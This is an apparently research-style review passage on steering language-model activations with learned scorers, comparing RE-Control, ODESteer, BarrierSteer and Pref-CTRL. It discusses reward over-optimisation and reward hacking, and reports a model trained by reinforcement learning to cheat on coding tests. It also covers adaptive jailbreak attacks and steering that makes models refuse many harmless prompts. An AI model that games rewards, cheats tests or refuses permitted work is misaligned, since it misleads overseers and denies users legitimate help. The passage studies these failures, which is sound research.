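| −0.5a₁ + 1.5a₂ | 0 | +1.58 | −0.32 |

The last scorer's output rises fastest, and it is the only scorer that makes the text worse. Testing on more data of the same kind would not distinguish the scorers, because all four agree whenever a₁ = a₂. High accuracy on held-out data therefore does not guarantee that a scorer gives a good steering direction.

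The same problem arises in the design of molecules and materials, where researchers train a model, called a surrogate, on past experiments and follow its gradient towards a better design. Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching* that when several surrogates fit the data equally well but imperfectly, it is unclear which has the most accurate gradient.

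Real activations do not lie exactly on a line, so the data would contain some evidence against the bad scorers, but it may be very weak. If a₁ has a standard deviation of 1 and a₂ − a₁ has a standard deviation of 0.01, the harmful scorer accounts for 99.98 per cent of the variation in true quality, and noise in the training rewards would easily hide the rest.

A penalty on large weights helps a linear scorer. In this example it favours 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₂, whose gradient runs along the line on which the data lie, so the same step improves the true quality by 0.71. Neural networks are less predictable because their random initial weights give them an arbitrary slope across the line, and training on data from the line may do little to correct it.

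A threshold does not avoid the problem. With the harmful scorer, an activation at (2, 2) and a threshold of 2.5, the shortest correction leads to (1.9, 2.3). The score there is exactly 2.5, so h rises from −0.5 to zero as intended, but the true quality falls from 2 to 1.9. Adding a margin of 0.5 moves the corrected activation to (1.8, 2.6) and lowers the true quality to 1.8. The margin protects against errors in the score's level, but here it increases the harm because it lengthens an edit in the wrong direction.

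Hoang and colleagues proved a limit on how much a wrong gradient can cost. They compared m steps of size λ along the surrogate's gradient with m steps along the true one. In the notation used here, the difference in final quality is at most

mλℓ(1 + λμ)^(m−1) × (largest value of |∇s* − ∇s|)

where ℓ is the fastest rate at which the true quality can change and μ is the fastest rate at which its gradient can change. If λ is no more than 1/m, the limit stays roughly constant however many steps there are. RE-Control's published settings are far outside that range. If ℓ were 1 and μ were 0.1, the limit would be 62 times the gradient error for Vicuna-7B and about 2,060 times for Falcon-7B. These are worst cases, and actual losses could be much smaller, but the theorem gives little assurance about long climbs.

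Gradient errors also grow as training data becomes scarce. In *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate for a standard test function of four variables. Its gradient error was much larger when it was trained on a small fraction of the 8,000 examples than on all of them. A scorer used to steer a language model has to get the gradient right for about a thousand times as many variables.

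Random gradient errors are more likely to make an edit useless than to reverse its effect. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random error is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. If the error is ten times as long as the true gradient, a step achieves only about a tenth of the gain that a step of the same length along the true gradient would. Reversing the edit's effect takes a systematic error, such as a reward model that favours long answers when users want short ones.

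### Selecting for high scores also selects for errors

Random errors stop averaging out once a program selects for high scores. The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and a program keeps the highest-scoring one. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated the item's value, so the winner pays too much.

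If 100 responses are equally good and the scorer's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the scorer will overrate the highest-scoring response by 2.5 points on average, and choosing that response will not improve quality. If the true quality of the responses instead varies as much as the errors do, the highest-scoring response will score about 3.5 points above average, and half of that lead will be due to better quality.

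So errors of this kind reduce the benefit of selection without making the text worse than average. The text gets worse than average only if the highest scores go to bad responses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a model that can produce only three outputs. The score is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature.

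| Output | Frequency | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The scorer looks useful on ordinary samples because it ranks A above B and because C hardly ever appears. With these figures, best-of-n sampling gives the following averages.

| Responses sampled | Average score | Average true quality |
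|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 19 | 0.626 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Selecting the highest-scoring response from a few samples mostly replaces B with A, which improves true quality. With many samples, at least one is likely to be C, which is always selected because it scores highest, even though its true quality is low. True quality therefore peaks at four samples and by 19 is lower than with no selection, although the score keeps rising.

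Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in a 2022 scaling study, using a fixed reward model in place of human judges so they could track the "true" reward as well as the score. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the true reward first rose with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence and later declined. This divergence measures how far the optimised model's responses have drifted from those of the original.

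The decline is common but not certain. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of sampling methods that includes best-of-n, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation gets stronger, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which overstates the result, since the true reward can also rise throughout.

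Their experiments show how little scorer error is needed to cause harm. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and built a scorer that was exactly right except near the top of its range, where higher scores went to worse responses. When the faulty region covered only the top 5 per cent of responses, a softer selection method, which sometimes picks a lower-scoring response, achieved 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-n from about 50 samples onwards. Such a fault would barely have changed the scorer's average accuracy.

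### More data allows only slightly more optimisation

Aouad and colleagues asked how far a developer can safely optimise a reward model trained on a given number of human comparisons. In a simplified model of the problem, they proved that the average gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards among responses, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.001 and M is 10,000, the logarithm is about 3, so the gain cannot exceed 2.5σ, and raising K above 3 does not change that limit. Raising M thirtyfold, to 300,000, increases the limit by 45 per cent, to 3.6σ.

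Tests of the square-root-of-a-logarithm formula used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 of the judge's comparisons. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in performance.

This does not give a developer a number for steering strength, because K measures change in the distribution of the text, steering strength measures distance in activation space, and there is no fixed conversion between them. The proof also treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third, whereas scorers are useful only because they generalise from one activation to another. The broad pattern probably still applies, so a scorer trained on ten times as much data may allow somewhat stronger steering, but not nearly ten times as strong.

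*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about AI agents that pursue an imperfect reward. If an agent's capabilities are limited enough, some imperfect reward would improve matters, however little information the designers provide about the true reward. The result does not show that the reward a developer has trained would do so.

### Gradient ascent reaches further than sampling

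Best-of-n can choose only among responses that the language model wrote unaided. In the three-output example, the program has to wait for C to turn up, which takes 50 samples on average. A gradient can lead towards a rare error directly. If e is the scorer's error, so that s = s* + e, then

∇s = ∇s* + ∇e

and each step climbs the error as readily as the quality.

In *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) regard this longer reach as an advantage. They tested best-of-n with three Llama base models on 520 harmful requests. Going from 32 samples to 64 raised the average reward for every model but left the share of harmful answers almost unchanged, at about 44, 28 and 9 per cent. Their own method, SEA, follows a reward model's gradient to adjust the token scores of a whole response at once. It earned higher rewards than best-of-64 and did better on measures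 of safety, truthfulness and reasoning. The higher rewards are weak evidence of better responses, because the same reward model guided the edits and graded the results, but the other measures suggest that the gradient pointed in a useful direction.

Whether the scorer stays accurate depends on how large the edit is. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) says that gradient ascent can exploit regions where a model overestimates performance "without warning". There is no warning because an ordinary network returns a single number, which doesn't show whether the input resembles its training data.

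A scorer can even start with a good direction and still do harm later. Let the true quality be s* = a₁ − a₂², and let a₂ be zero throughout the training data. The scorer s = a₁ + 0.5a₂ makes no errors on that data. Starting from (0, 0), an edit of length t along its gradient has these effects:

| Length of edit | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 0.69 |
| 2.24 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
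| 4.47 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 11.18 | −11.06 |

The two gradients are only 27 degrees apart at the original activation, so testing the direction there would not have revealed a serious problem. The first steps help, but the damage from moving a₂ grows with the square of the distance, and beyond a length of 2.24 each step does more harm than good.

*Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar early pattern in DNA design. Gradient ascent on a surrogate continuously raised the surrogate's predicted score. The score from the model used as the judge also improved markedly at the start, but a gap opened between the two scores. An inaccurate scorer can therefore be useful for a short edit but harmful for a long one.

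### Changes that the scorer does not measure

In the last example, a₂ stands for anything that affects the text and that the scorer misjudges. For a truthfulness scorer, it might be grammar or arithmetic ability. The edit could damage either of these even if the scorer were entirely right about truthfulness.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, proposed a way to measure such side effects. Let u be the edit, and let x be an activation from ordinary text, with all activations scaled to length one. Their measure is

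D = average of (x·u)², over many ordinary activations x

An edit has a high D if it moves the activation along directions that the model uses often or strongly, so two edits of the same length can have very different side effects. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, accuracy on six benchmarks fell as D rose, with a correlation below −0.9. Stronger steering would both increase D and reduce accuracy, which may explain part of the correlation.

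On Gemma-2-9B-IT, adding a fixed vector strongly enough to produce the desired behaviour 30 to 40 per cent of the time lowered performance on other tasks by 10 to 20 per cent.

An edit with a low D can still point the wrong way. In the example where a₁ and a₂ are always equal, the ideal edit, a unit step along a₁, has D = 0.5. A unit step along the gradient of the harmful scorer, −0.5a₁ + 1.5a₂, has D = 0.2. The harmful edit looks safer because it moves activations mostly perpendicular to the line on which ordinary activations lie. Movement in that direction adds little to D, and the scorer has never been tested there. Nguyen and colleagues' method takes the target direction as given and reduces the damage to everything else, so it cannot correct a wrong target.

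### A scorer trained on text without steering

Even a scorer with no training error can lead a steering program to choose the wrong edit if it predicts the wrong quantity. RE-Control's value function predicts the average reward if no more edits follow. Suppose an edit could lead to either of two activations. Without further edits, the first would earn an average reward of 5 and the second 4, but later edits will change these rewards to 3 and 6. A value function that perfectly predicts the rewards without further edits still ranks the first activation higher, so the program chooses it.

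The mismatch can also build up over a response. After 50 edited tokens, the text may be something the unsteered model would almost never have written. The scorer then receives an activation unlike those it was trained on, even before the program edits it.

A scorer can remain accurate when the model changes, yet its edits can still have side effects. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, trained a scorer to detect cheating on coding tasks, using activations from GPT-OSS-20B, which hardly ever cheated, as it read synthetic examples. They then applied the scorer, unchanged, to a version of the model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. It scored a randomly chosen cheating token higher than a randomly chosen honest one 99.5 per cent of the time. Steering with this scorer eliminated the detected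 cheating and kept every honest answer that had already passed the tests, but more responses ended without any answer.

### False alarms and misses

A program that edits only below a threshold can also misjudge when to edit. In a false alarm, an acceptable activation scores below the threshold and the program edits it unnecessarily. In a miss, an unacceptable activation scores above the threshold and the program leaves it unchanged. A program that always climbs avoids these two errors because it doesn't use a threshold, but it risks a bad direction on every activation.

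False alarms add up because the program checks every token. If a scorer wrongly rejects one harmless activation in 1,000, and its errors are independent, 26 per cent of harmless 300-token responses will get at least one unnecessary edit. Real errors tend to cluster, so fewer responses are edited unnecessarily, but those responses get more edits. Copied labels make clusters likely in the ambiguous opening words of an answer.

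The size of an unnecessary edit depends on the correction rule. BarrierSteer roughly restores the previous token's score after a sudden drop, so a brief scorer error causes a larger edit than is needed to meet the threshold.

Some apparent false alarms are errors in the labels. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's scorer caught every response that their rules counted as cheating, out of 553 in total, and flagged 14 that the rules counted as honest. The rules checked only the final answer. When a language model judged the reasoning as well, it found passages related to cheating in ten of the 14. One of these responses committed to a cheat but ended before any code.

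If the scorer's errors are independent, checking every token should make misses rarer, since the program has many chances to catch a harmful response. But a scorer whose training data lacked a certain kind of harm may give high scores to an entire response of that kind. Tran and colleagues set BarrierSteer's threshold at zero for simplicity, although their equations allow a higher one. Raising it would catch more borderline cases but cause more false alarms, and it would still miss harmful text that scores far above zero. The program would make no edits to such a response, and the record would look the same as for a harmless one.

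## What experiments show about scorer quality

To test scorer quality directly, researchers would steer one language model with several scorers of known accuracy, keep everything else the same and compare the resulting texts. The main experiments on these methods instead compare steering with no steering, one training loss with another, curved boundaries with flat ones, and weak edits with strong ones. Some still provide evidence about scorers, because they compare two scorers that differ in only one or two respects or use the same scorer for two kinds of edit.

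### RE-Control's original tests

For each prompt, Kong and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the language model's answer and an answer that people had preferred in the dataset, each from 1 to 10. The win rate is the percentage of prompts for which the language model's answer got the higher rating.

| Win rate (%) | Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | Falcon-7B, HH-RLHF | Vicuna-7B, SHP | Llama-3-8B, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
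| No steering | 57.6 | 42.3 | 40.3 | 56.3 |
| Fixed vector | 64.3 | 52.6 | 49.3 | 57.0 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 66.0 | 52.3 | 56.6 | 59.6 |
| Controlled decoding, same scorer | 74.6 | 49.6 | 41.0 | 64.0 |
| RE-Control | 75.6 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 71.0 |
| RE-Control and instruction | 80.3 | 62.6 | 63.6 | 77.0 |

The improvement over no steering is too large to be due to chance. GPT-4 judged answers to 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, so each win rate has a standard error of nearly three percentage points. The gains of 18 points for Vicuna and 16 for Falcon are four to five times the standard error of the difference. But RE-Control's one-point lead over controlled decoding on Vicuna is a difference of three answers, which could be due to chance.

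In a typical example of how steering changes an answer, a user asks Vicuna for the easiest way to lie their way to the top of an organisation. Both the steered and unsteered models begin by saying that there is no easy way. The unsteered model then lists tactics such as exaggerating one's skills, while the steered model warns that lying damages trust and recommends honest work.

Some of this improvement doesn't require a scorer. The instruction in the table is one sentence telling the model that the assistant gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. For Vicuna on SHP, that sentence alone did almost as well as RE-Control. Adding the instruction to RE-Control raised the win rate by another 5 to 6 points in all four tests.

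The fixed vector also comes from a scorer, a linear model that predicts the reward from the activation at the end of the prompt. The model's weights serve as the steering direction for the whole answer. RE-Control beat this method by between 5 and 14 points. Both scorers use the same layer, but RE-Control's is nonlinear, was trained on every token of the response, and gives a direction that changes from token to token. The results do not show how much each of these differences contributed.

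Controlled decoding and RE-Control used the same scorer in different ways, and a large gain in reward was a poor sign of better answers. On Falcon, controlled decoding raised the average reward by 0.96 points and RE-Control raised it by 0.07, yet GPT-4 preferred RE-Control's answers. Controlled decoding also made Falcon's text more repetitive and less relevant to the prompt, according to the diversity and coherence measures, while RE-Control left both measures almost unchanged.

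The reward model itself can be a source of error. Kong and colleagues mention in a footnote that they first used a different public reward model, found it unreliable and replaced it. They did not publish a comparison of the two, which would have shown how unreliable rewards affect the answers when the rest of the method stays the same.

Kong and colleagues tested a scorer on unfamiliar prompts by applying value functions trained on HH-RLHF to HarmfulQA, a set of 1,960 harmful questions, with the prompt instruction added. GPT-4 compared the answers with those of the unsteered model, and RE-Control had the highest win rate of the methods tested on both Vicuna and Falcon. They left the reward model out of this evaluation because they expected it to be inaccurate on such data. If they were right, a scorer trained on that model's rewards still gave useful directions where the rewards were unreliable.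 However, HH-RLHF also contains many harmful requests, so the new questions may not have been very different from the training prompts.

### Weaker results on other models

Zhao and colleagues compared RE-Control with ODESteer on four models and three tasks. For helpfulness, a reward model compared each steered answer with the unsteered answer to the same prompt, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no effect. These win rates are not directly comparable with GPT-4's in the earlier tests, which used human-preferred answers for comparison. For truthfulness, the score is again the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. For toxicity, they gave the models 500 toxic prompts and scored the continuations with Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service, where lower scores are better.

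| | Falcon-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness win rate, RE-Control | 51.4% | 48.6% | 50.6% | 51.5% |
| Helpfulness win rate, ODESteer | 56.3% | 56.1% | 58.2% | 54.5% |
| TruthfulQA, no steering | 29.0% | 39.3% | 45.0% | 65.9% |
| TruthfulQA, RE-Control | 31.7% | 40.0% | 47.0% | 65.7% |
| TruthfulQA, ODESteer | 42.2% | 59.9% | 63.2% | 70.7% |
| Toxicity, no steering | 0.257 | 0.215 | 0.226 | 0.194 |
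| Toxicity, RE-Control | 0.219 | 0.130 | 0.164 | 0.156 |
| Toxicity, ODESteer | 0.188 | 0.109 | 0.116 | 0.121 |

RE-Control barely improved helpfulness, the kind of goal Kong and colleagues designed it for, and improved truthfulness only slightly. But it reduced toxicity by between 15 and 40 per cent, outperforming the difference in means and the linear probe on all four models. The text stayed about as fluent as before. On Mistral-7B, perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from 18.5 to 20.0.

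Scorer accuracy might explain this pattern. A few words can show that a sentence is toxic before it ends, but whether a claim is true may depend on its last word, so a scorer that grades unfinished text should be more accurate on toxicity. Inaccurate scoring, which Zhao and colleagues warn about, would then explain the results on the other two tasks.

The warning is reasonable, but Zhao and colleagues did not test it. They did not vary the value function's accuracy or report it for any of the tasks, and several other explanations fit their results equally well.

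RE-Control normally edits the last layer, but in this comparison every method edited the same middle layer. Zhao and colleagues chose that layer by testing the difference in means at each candidate layer on TruthfulQA and keeping the best one. Using one layer for all methods treats them equally in that respect, but a layer that suits a fixed vector may not suit a value function.

The baselines were also tuned differently. The linear probe and one other baseline were tested at a range of strengths, and the best result was reported. The rest generally used the settings from their original papers. This especially affects RE-Control, because its settings transfer badly from one model to another.

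Another difference is that Kong and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions, whereas Zhao and colleagues used base models, which have learned only to continue text. A base model may respond to a question by rambling or asking another one, and steering it slightly towards a higher reward may not change that. ODESteer worked on the same base models, but it learned from pairs of good and bad answers written by others, which may have given it clearer examples of what an answer should look like.

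### Changing only the training loss

The experiments in *Pref-CTRL* come closer to isolating the scorer. They keep the network, reward model and edit settings of the RE-Control baseline and change only the training loss. *Pref-CTRL* tests Vicuna-7B and Hermes-3-8B (a chat model built on Llama 3.1) on 1,000 prompts from each dataset. Three language models judged the answers against the human-preferred ones, and the table gives the win rates from two of these judges.

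| Win rate (%) | Vicuna, SHP | Hermes, SHP | Vicuna, HH-RLHF | Hermes, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Judge: Llama-3.3-70B* | | | | |
| RE-Control | 66.8 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 85.5 |
| With margin loss | 72.2 | 80.0 | 80.7 | 86.7 |
| With margin loss and regulariser | 73.5 | 80.4 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| *Judge: GPT-5.1* | | | | |
| RE-Control | 53.5 | 60.9 | 73.3 | 73.1 |
| With margin loss | 50.2 | 59.9 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
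| With margin loss and regulariser | 53.7 | 61.4 | 74.6 | 73.6 |

The third judge, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, brings the number of comparisons to 12. Without the regulariser, the margin loss improved the win rate in six and lowered it in six. With the regulariser, it improved the win rate in all 12, though often by very little. The researchers also tried the regulariser without the margin loss for Vicuna on SHP, where it lowered the average reward and improved the win rate under only one of the three judges.

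The two additions seem to work as a pair, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the judge. For Vicuna on SHP, the same answers showed a gain of 6.7 points with the Llama judge and 0.2 points, or two extra wins in 1,000, with GPT-5.1. *Pref-CTRL* marks even the smaller gain as statistically significant. If each answer counts only as a win or a loss, a net gain of two wins cannot pass a test at the 5 per cent level, so either the test used the judges' underlying ratings or the marker is a mistake.

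The average reward rose with the combined loss in all four settings, for example from −2.65 to −2.45 for Vicuna on SHP. But the reward model that measured this, UltraRM, had supplied the scorer's training rewards. Steering towards a reward model's score can make a method look better by that score than it does to other judges. The researchers also fine-tuned each model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model itself on the preference pairs. For Vicuna on HH-RLHF, all three judges ranked the fine-tuned model above every steered version, with GPT-5.1 giving it 81.2 per cent, yet it had the lowest average reward of them all.

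Even this comparison does not entirely separate the quality of the scorer from the strength of the edit. The new losses change the gaps between scores, so they probably also change how steep the scorer is. Two scorers can then move an activation by very different distances with the same step size and the same 100 updates. The scorer trained with the margin loss might have given a good direction but moved activations too far along it. Tuning the step size separately for each scorer would have settled this.

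The researchers also applied the trained scorers to two datasets they had not used for training: PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers 19 categories of harm, and Nectar, a collection of ranked responses from many language models.

| Training data | Test data | Judge | RE-Control | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama | 81.0% | 83.0% |
| SHP | PKU-SafeRLHF | DeepSeek | 73.0% | 75.0% |
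| HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama | 78.0% | 80.0% |
| HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | DeepSeek | 65.0% | 67.0% |
| HH-RLHF | Nectar | Llama | 30.7% | 32.3% |
| HH-RLHF | Nectar | DeepSeek | 33.7% | 35.7% |

The gains are all about two points. The two judges graded the same answers, so there are only three separate comparisons, which makes this consistency less impressive. The Nectar percentages are all whole numbers or thirds, which suggests a sample of 300 prompts instead of the 1,000 described elsewhere in *Pref-CTRL*, so two points would be six answers. The results give some reason to think the better scorer stays better on new data, but they are too small to show by how much.

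The improved scorer also did not clearly beat a simpler approach, conditional activation steering (CAST), which adds a fixed vector only when an activation meets a learned condition. For Hermes on HH-RLHF, CAST scored slightly higher with the Llama and GPT-5.1 judges, but the value function scored 4.4 points higher with the DeepSeek judge.

### Curved boundaries against flat ones

ODESteer and the linear probe are another useful comparison because both use logistic regression on the same activations, but only ODESteer's scorer is nonlinear. One-step ODESteer beat the linear probe on TruthfulQA and on the other two tasks that Zhao and colleagues tested. On Llama-3.1-8B, its helpfulness win rate was 56.6 per cent, against 51.0 for the linear probe, and its toxicity was 0.123, against 0.185. Using ten steps instead of one raised the win rate by only another 1.6 points and lowered toxicity to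 0.116.

This is good evidence that the form of the scorer matters. The evidence would be stronger with a measure of how well each scorer separates truthful from false answers, or toxic from harmless text, on examples outside the training data. A nonlinear scorer might classify no more accurately than a linear one and still steer better, because its gradient can differ from one activation to the next.

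Tran and colleagues made a similar comparison for safety. They retrained their 14 category barriers as linear probes on the same data and compared the probes with the original five-layer networks by steering Qwen2-1.5B on 1,120 new prompts.

| Harmful responses | Linear barriers | Neural barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Two worst violations only | 12.44% | 10.60% |
| Full quadratic program | 8.87% | 1.82% |
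| Merged into one barrier | 2.89% | 0.86% |

The neural barriers did better than the linear ones in every row. But linear barriers merged into one did much better than neural barriers used with a program that acted on only the two worst violations. How the program combines the scores can therefore matter as much as the quality of the scorers. With the same neural barriers, harmful responses ranged from 0.7 per cent when the merging constant κ was 0.03 to 9.0 per cent when it was 5. The 9.0 per cent is nearly twice the average for a single barrier, so adding 13 more barriers led to more harmful responses when κ was badly chosen.

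The steering that produced these low rates may also have badly degraded the model's output. The experiment used a steering strength of α = 1 and, for the merged barriers in the table, κ = 0.01. Tran and colleagues report only how many responses were harmful, and gibberish counts as harmless just as a refusal does. In a separate test on Gemma-2-9B, with four barriers and α = 0.2, lowering κ from 100 to 1 cut accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 71 to 44 per cent. The rate of successful attacks was zero at both settings, so a developer who looked only at safety would have missed the drop. Without a measure of quality for the 14-barrier experiment, we cannot tell whether the neural barriers identified harm more precisely than the linear ones or just disrupted more of the text.

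A scorer that detects harm well can also fail to prevent it if paired with the wrong edit. Tran and colleagues saw this on Gemma-2-9B when they used BarrierSteer's networks to trigger fixed edits. Without a defence, 19.5 per cent of attacks succeeded. Adding the difference in means lowered this to 18.2 per cent, and removing the component along that direction lowered it to 12.5 per cent. With BarrierSteer's usual correction, no attack succeeded.

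### Increasing the strength

Strength sweeps test how far a scorer stays useful as edits move activations away from those it was trained on. Kong and colleagues steered Vicuna on 1,000 HH-RLHF prompts, varying the step size and the number of updates. The average reward rose and then fell as the step size grew, and it rose, fell and rose again as the number of updates grew. Under heavy optimisation, coherence and diversity dropped almost to zero, as the text became repetitive and had little to do with the prompt. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose at first and then declined with more updates.

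The decline in reward suggests that raising the value function's score had stopped increasing the reward it was trained to predict. Kong and colleagues suggest a more mechanical cause, that large steps make the computed edit inaccurate. Both explanations are plausible, and the value function's scores would distinguish them. The scorer was wrong if its score kept rising while the reward fell, but the steps had overshot if both fell. The later rise in reward points to a different problem. If it came from the collapsed text, the reward model was scoring nonsense highly, and even a value function that predicted the reward perfectly would have steered the language model towards such text.

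*Pref-CTRL* reports a similar but gentler curve. With both added losses, the average reward for Hermes on HH-RLHF peaked at a step size of about 0.5 and at 100 updates, and larger values of either lowered it. The researchers ran this sweep on test prompts and plotted only the reward, so the results don't show how the scorer would have done on fresh prompts or whether the text deteriorated before the reward did.

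Zhao and colleagues varied ODESteer's strength T on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B. The method worked well over a middle range of T, but had too little effect below that range and produced worse text above it. Within the range, it had few side effects. Steering with the scorer trained on TruthfulQA lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU from 61.8 to 60.9 per cent, and changed its accuracy on two other tests of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 0.3 points. On TruthfulQA itself, the share of truthful answers rose from 46.2 to 67.0 per cent, while the share of informative answers fell slightly, from 97.4 to 94.4 per cent.

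Tran and colleagues measured more side effects than the other groups. Besides MMLU, they used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured how often the model refused 250 harmless prompts from XSTest. They also counted successes separately for standard attacks and adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defended model. The results for Qwen2-1.5B with κ = 100 are as follows.

| α | Standard attacks succeeding | Adaptive attacks succeeding | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
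|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.9% | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 69.7% | 43.6% | 10.7% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

The weakest setting was nearly as effective against standard attacks as the stronger ones. Stronger settings mainly helped against adaptive attacks, more than half of which still succeeded at α = 0.001. Raising α to 0.01 cut that share to a quarter with little further loss of usefulness. Raising it to 0.1 halved the remaining share but doubled the refusals. At α = 1, the model refused three in four harmless prompts and lost a third of its accuracy on MMLU, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

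Oddly, GSM8K accuracy halves at the weakest setting and then barely changes until α is above 0.1. BarrierSteer's scorer is probably not the cause, because SaP, a fixed steering vector and the removal of a fixed direction all gave between 12.4 and 13.1 per cent on the same model. Four such different edits are unlikely to do the same amount of damage by coincidence, and only the removal of a direction had a similar effect on Gemma-2-9B's mathematics. Some shared feature of the test on Qwen, such as the steering software or the answer format, may be responsible.

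The right strength varied between models. For Ministral-8B, going from α = 0.1 to 0.2 raised refusals of harmless prompts from 21 to 68 per cent and cut GSM8K accuracy from 63 to 10 per cent. Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, refused 32 to 35 per cent of harmless prompts at every strength, and at α = 0.1 it also kept its scores on four further tests of instruction following, factual accuracy, conversation and graduate-level science. Standard attacks on Gemma almost never succeeded from α = 0.01 upwards, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time at every strength of steering along the scorer's gradient, compared with 70 per cent without steering.

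Tran and colleagues write that their main results use α = 0.01, but for three of the four models those results match the α = 0.1 rows of their sweep. The fall in Ministral-8B's attack success rate from 51 per cent to under 1 per cent therefore seems to have been measured at α = 0.1; at α = 0.01 the rate fell only to 8.6 per cent. The theorem guarantees that each edit shrinks a shortfall by about 10 per cent at α = 0.1, compared with 1 per cent at α = 0.01, but the measured effect was much larger.

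### One recipe, several scorers

The variation in BarrierSteer's results between training runs is the closest these experiments come to testing the effect of scorer quality. Tran and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds and reported the standard deviation of each result. They did not sample tokens randomly during testing, so most of the variation probably comes from differences between the trained barriers.

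Results sometimes varied widely between barriers. For Ministral-8B at α = 0.001, the average success rate of standard attacks was 18 per cent, with a standard deviation of 25, so some barriers must have blocked nearly every attack while at least one let a large share succeed. For Qwen2-1.5B at α = 0.1, refusals of harmless prompts averaged 60 per cent, with a standard deviation of 22. Some barriers evidently made the model refuse these prompts far more often than others did, although the data, the network and the strength were the same.

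Other settings gave much steadier results. At α = 0.01, Qwen2-1.5B's refusals varied by only 1.5 points between runs. Stronger edits may make the differences between scorers more visible. A developer who trains one scorer and tests it at one strength could therefore get an unusually good or bad result without knowing it.

Each run produced a scorer whose accuracy on held-out activations would have been easy to measure. Plotting that accuracy against each run's attack success rate and refusals would show whether the more accurate scorers steered better.

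## Testing a scorer and setting the threshold

No published experiment shows how accurate a scorer must be for steering with it to improve the text, so developers have to test each new scorer. The tests below start with those that take the least effort, so a scorer that fails an early test can be retrained before anyone runs the later ones. The tests need prompts that weren't used to train the scorer. One set is for choosing settings, and another should stay unused until the final comparison.

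### Check the scores before editing anything

The developer first runs the language model without steering, records its activations and has each response judged. A common measure of the scorer's ranking accuracy is AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen activation from a good response higher than one from a bad response. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. All the activations from one response should go into either the training set or the held-out set, because a scorer trained on some of them can do well on the rest by recognising the response.

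A scorer can rank activations correctly and still give scores that are too high or too low, which matters for any program that uses a threshold. To check for this, the developer groups held-out activations by score and averages the final rewards in each group. If activations that score about 4 lead to an average reward of 2.5, then a threshold of 4 in effect requires only 2.5. Isotonic regression corrects the scores by fitting a non-decreasing curve from score to average reward. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to a probe's outputs, then used the corrected outputs to set a separate steering strength for each question. The corrected scores are useful for choosing ε but not for computing the edit, because the fitted curve has flat steps where the gradient is zero.

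Both checks should be repeated at several token positions, such as the first ten tokens, the middle and the end, because a scorer trained on finished answers may do little better than chance mid-sentence. Ranking near the start may also be poor because the outcome is still undecided. Sampling several continuations from the same position shows whether this is the case. If half turn out well and half badly, no scorer could have predicted the result from that position.

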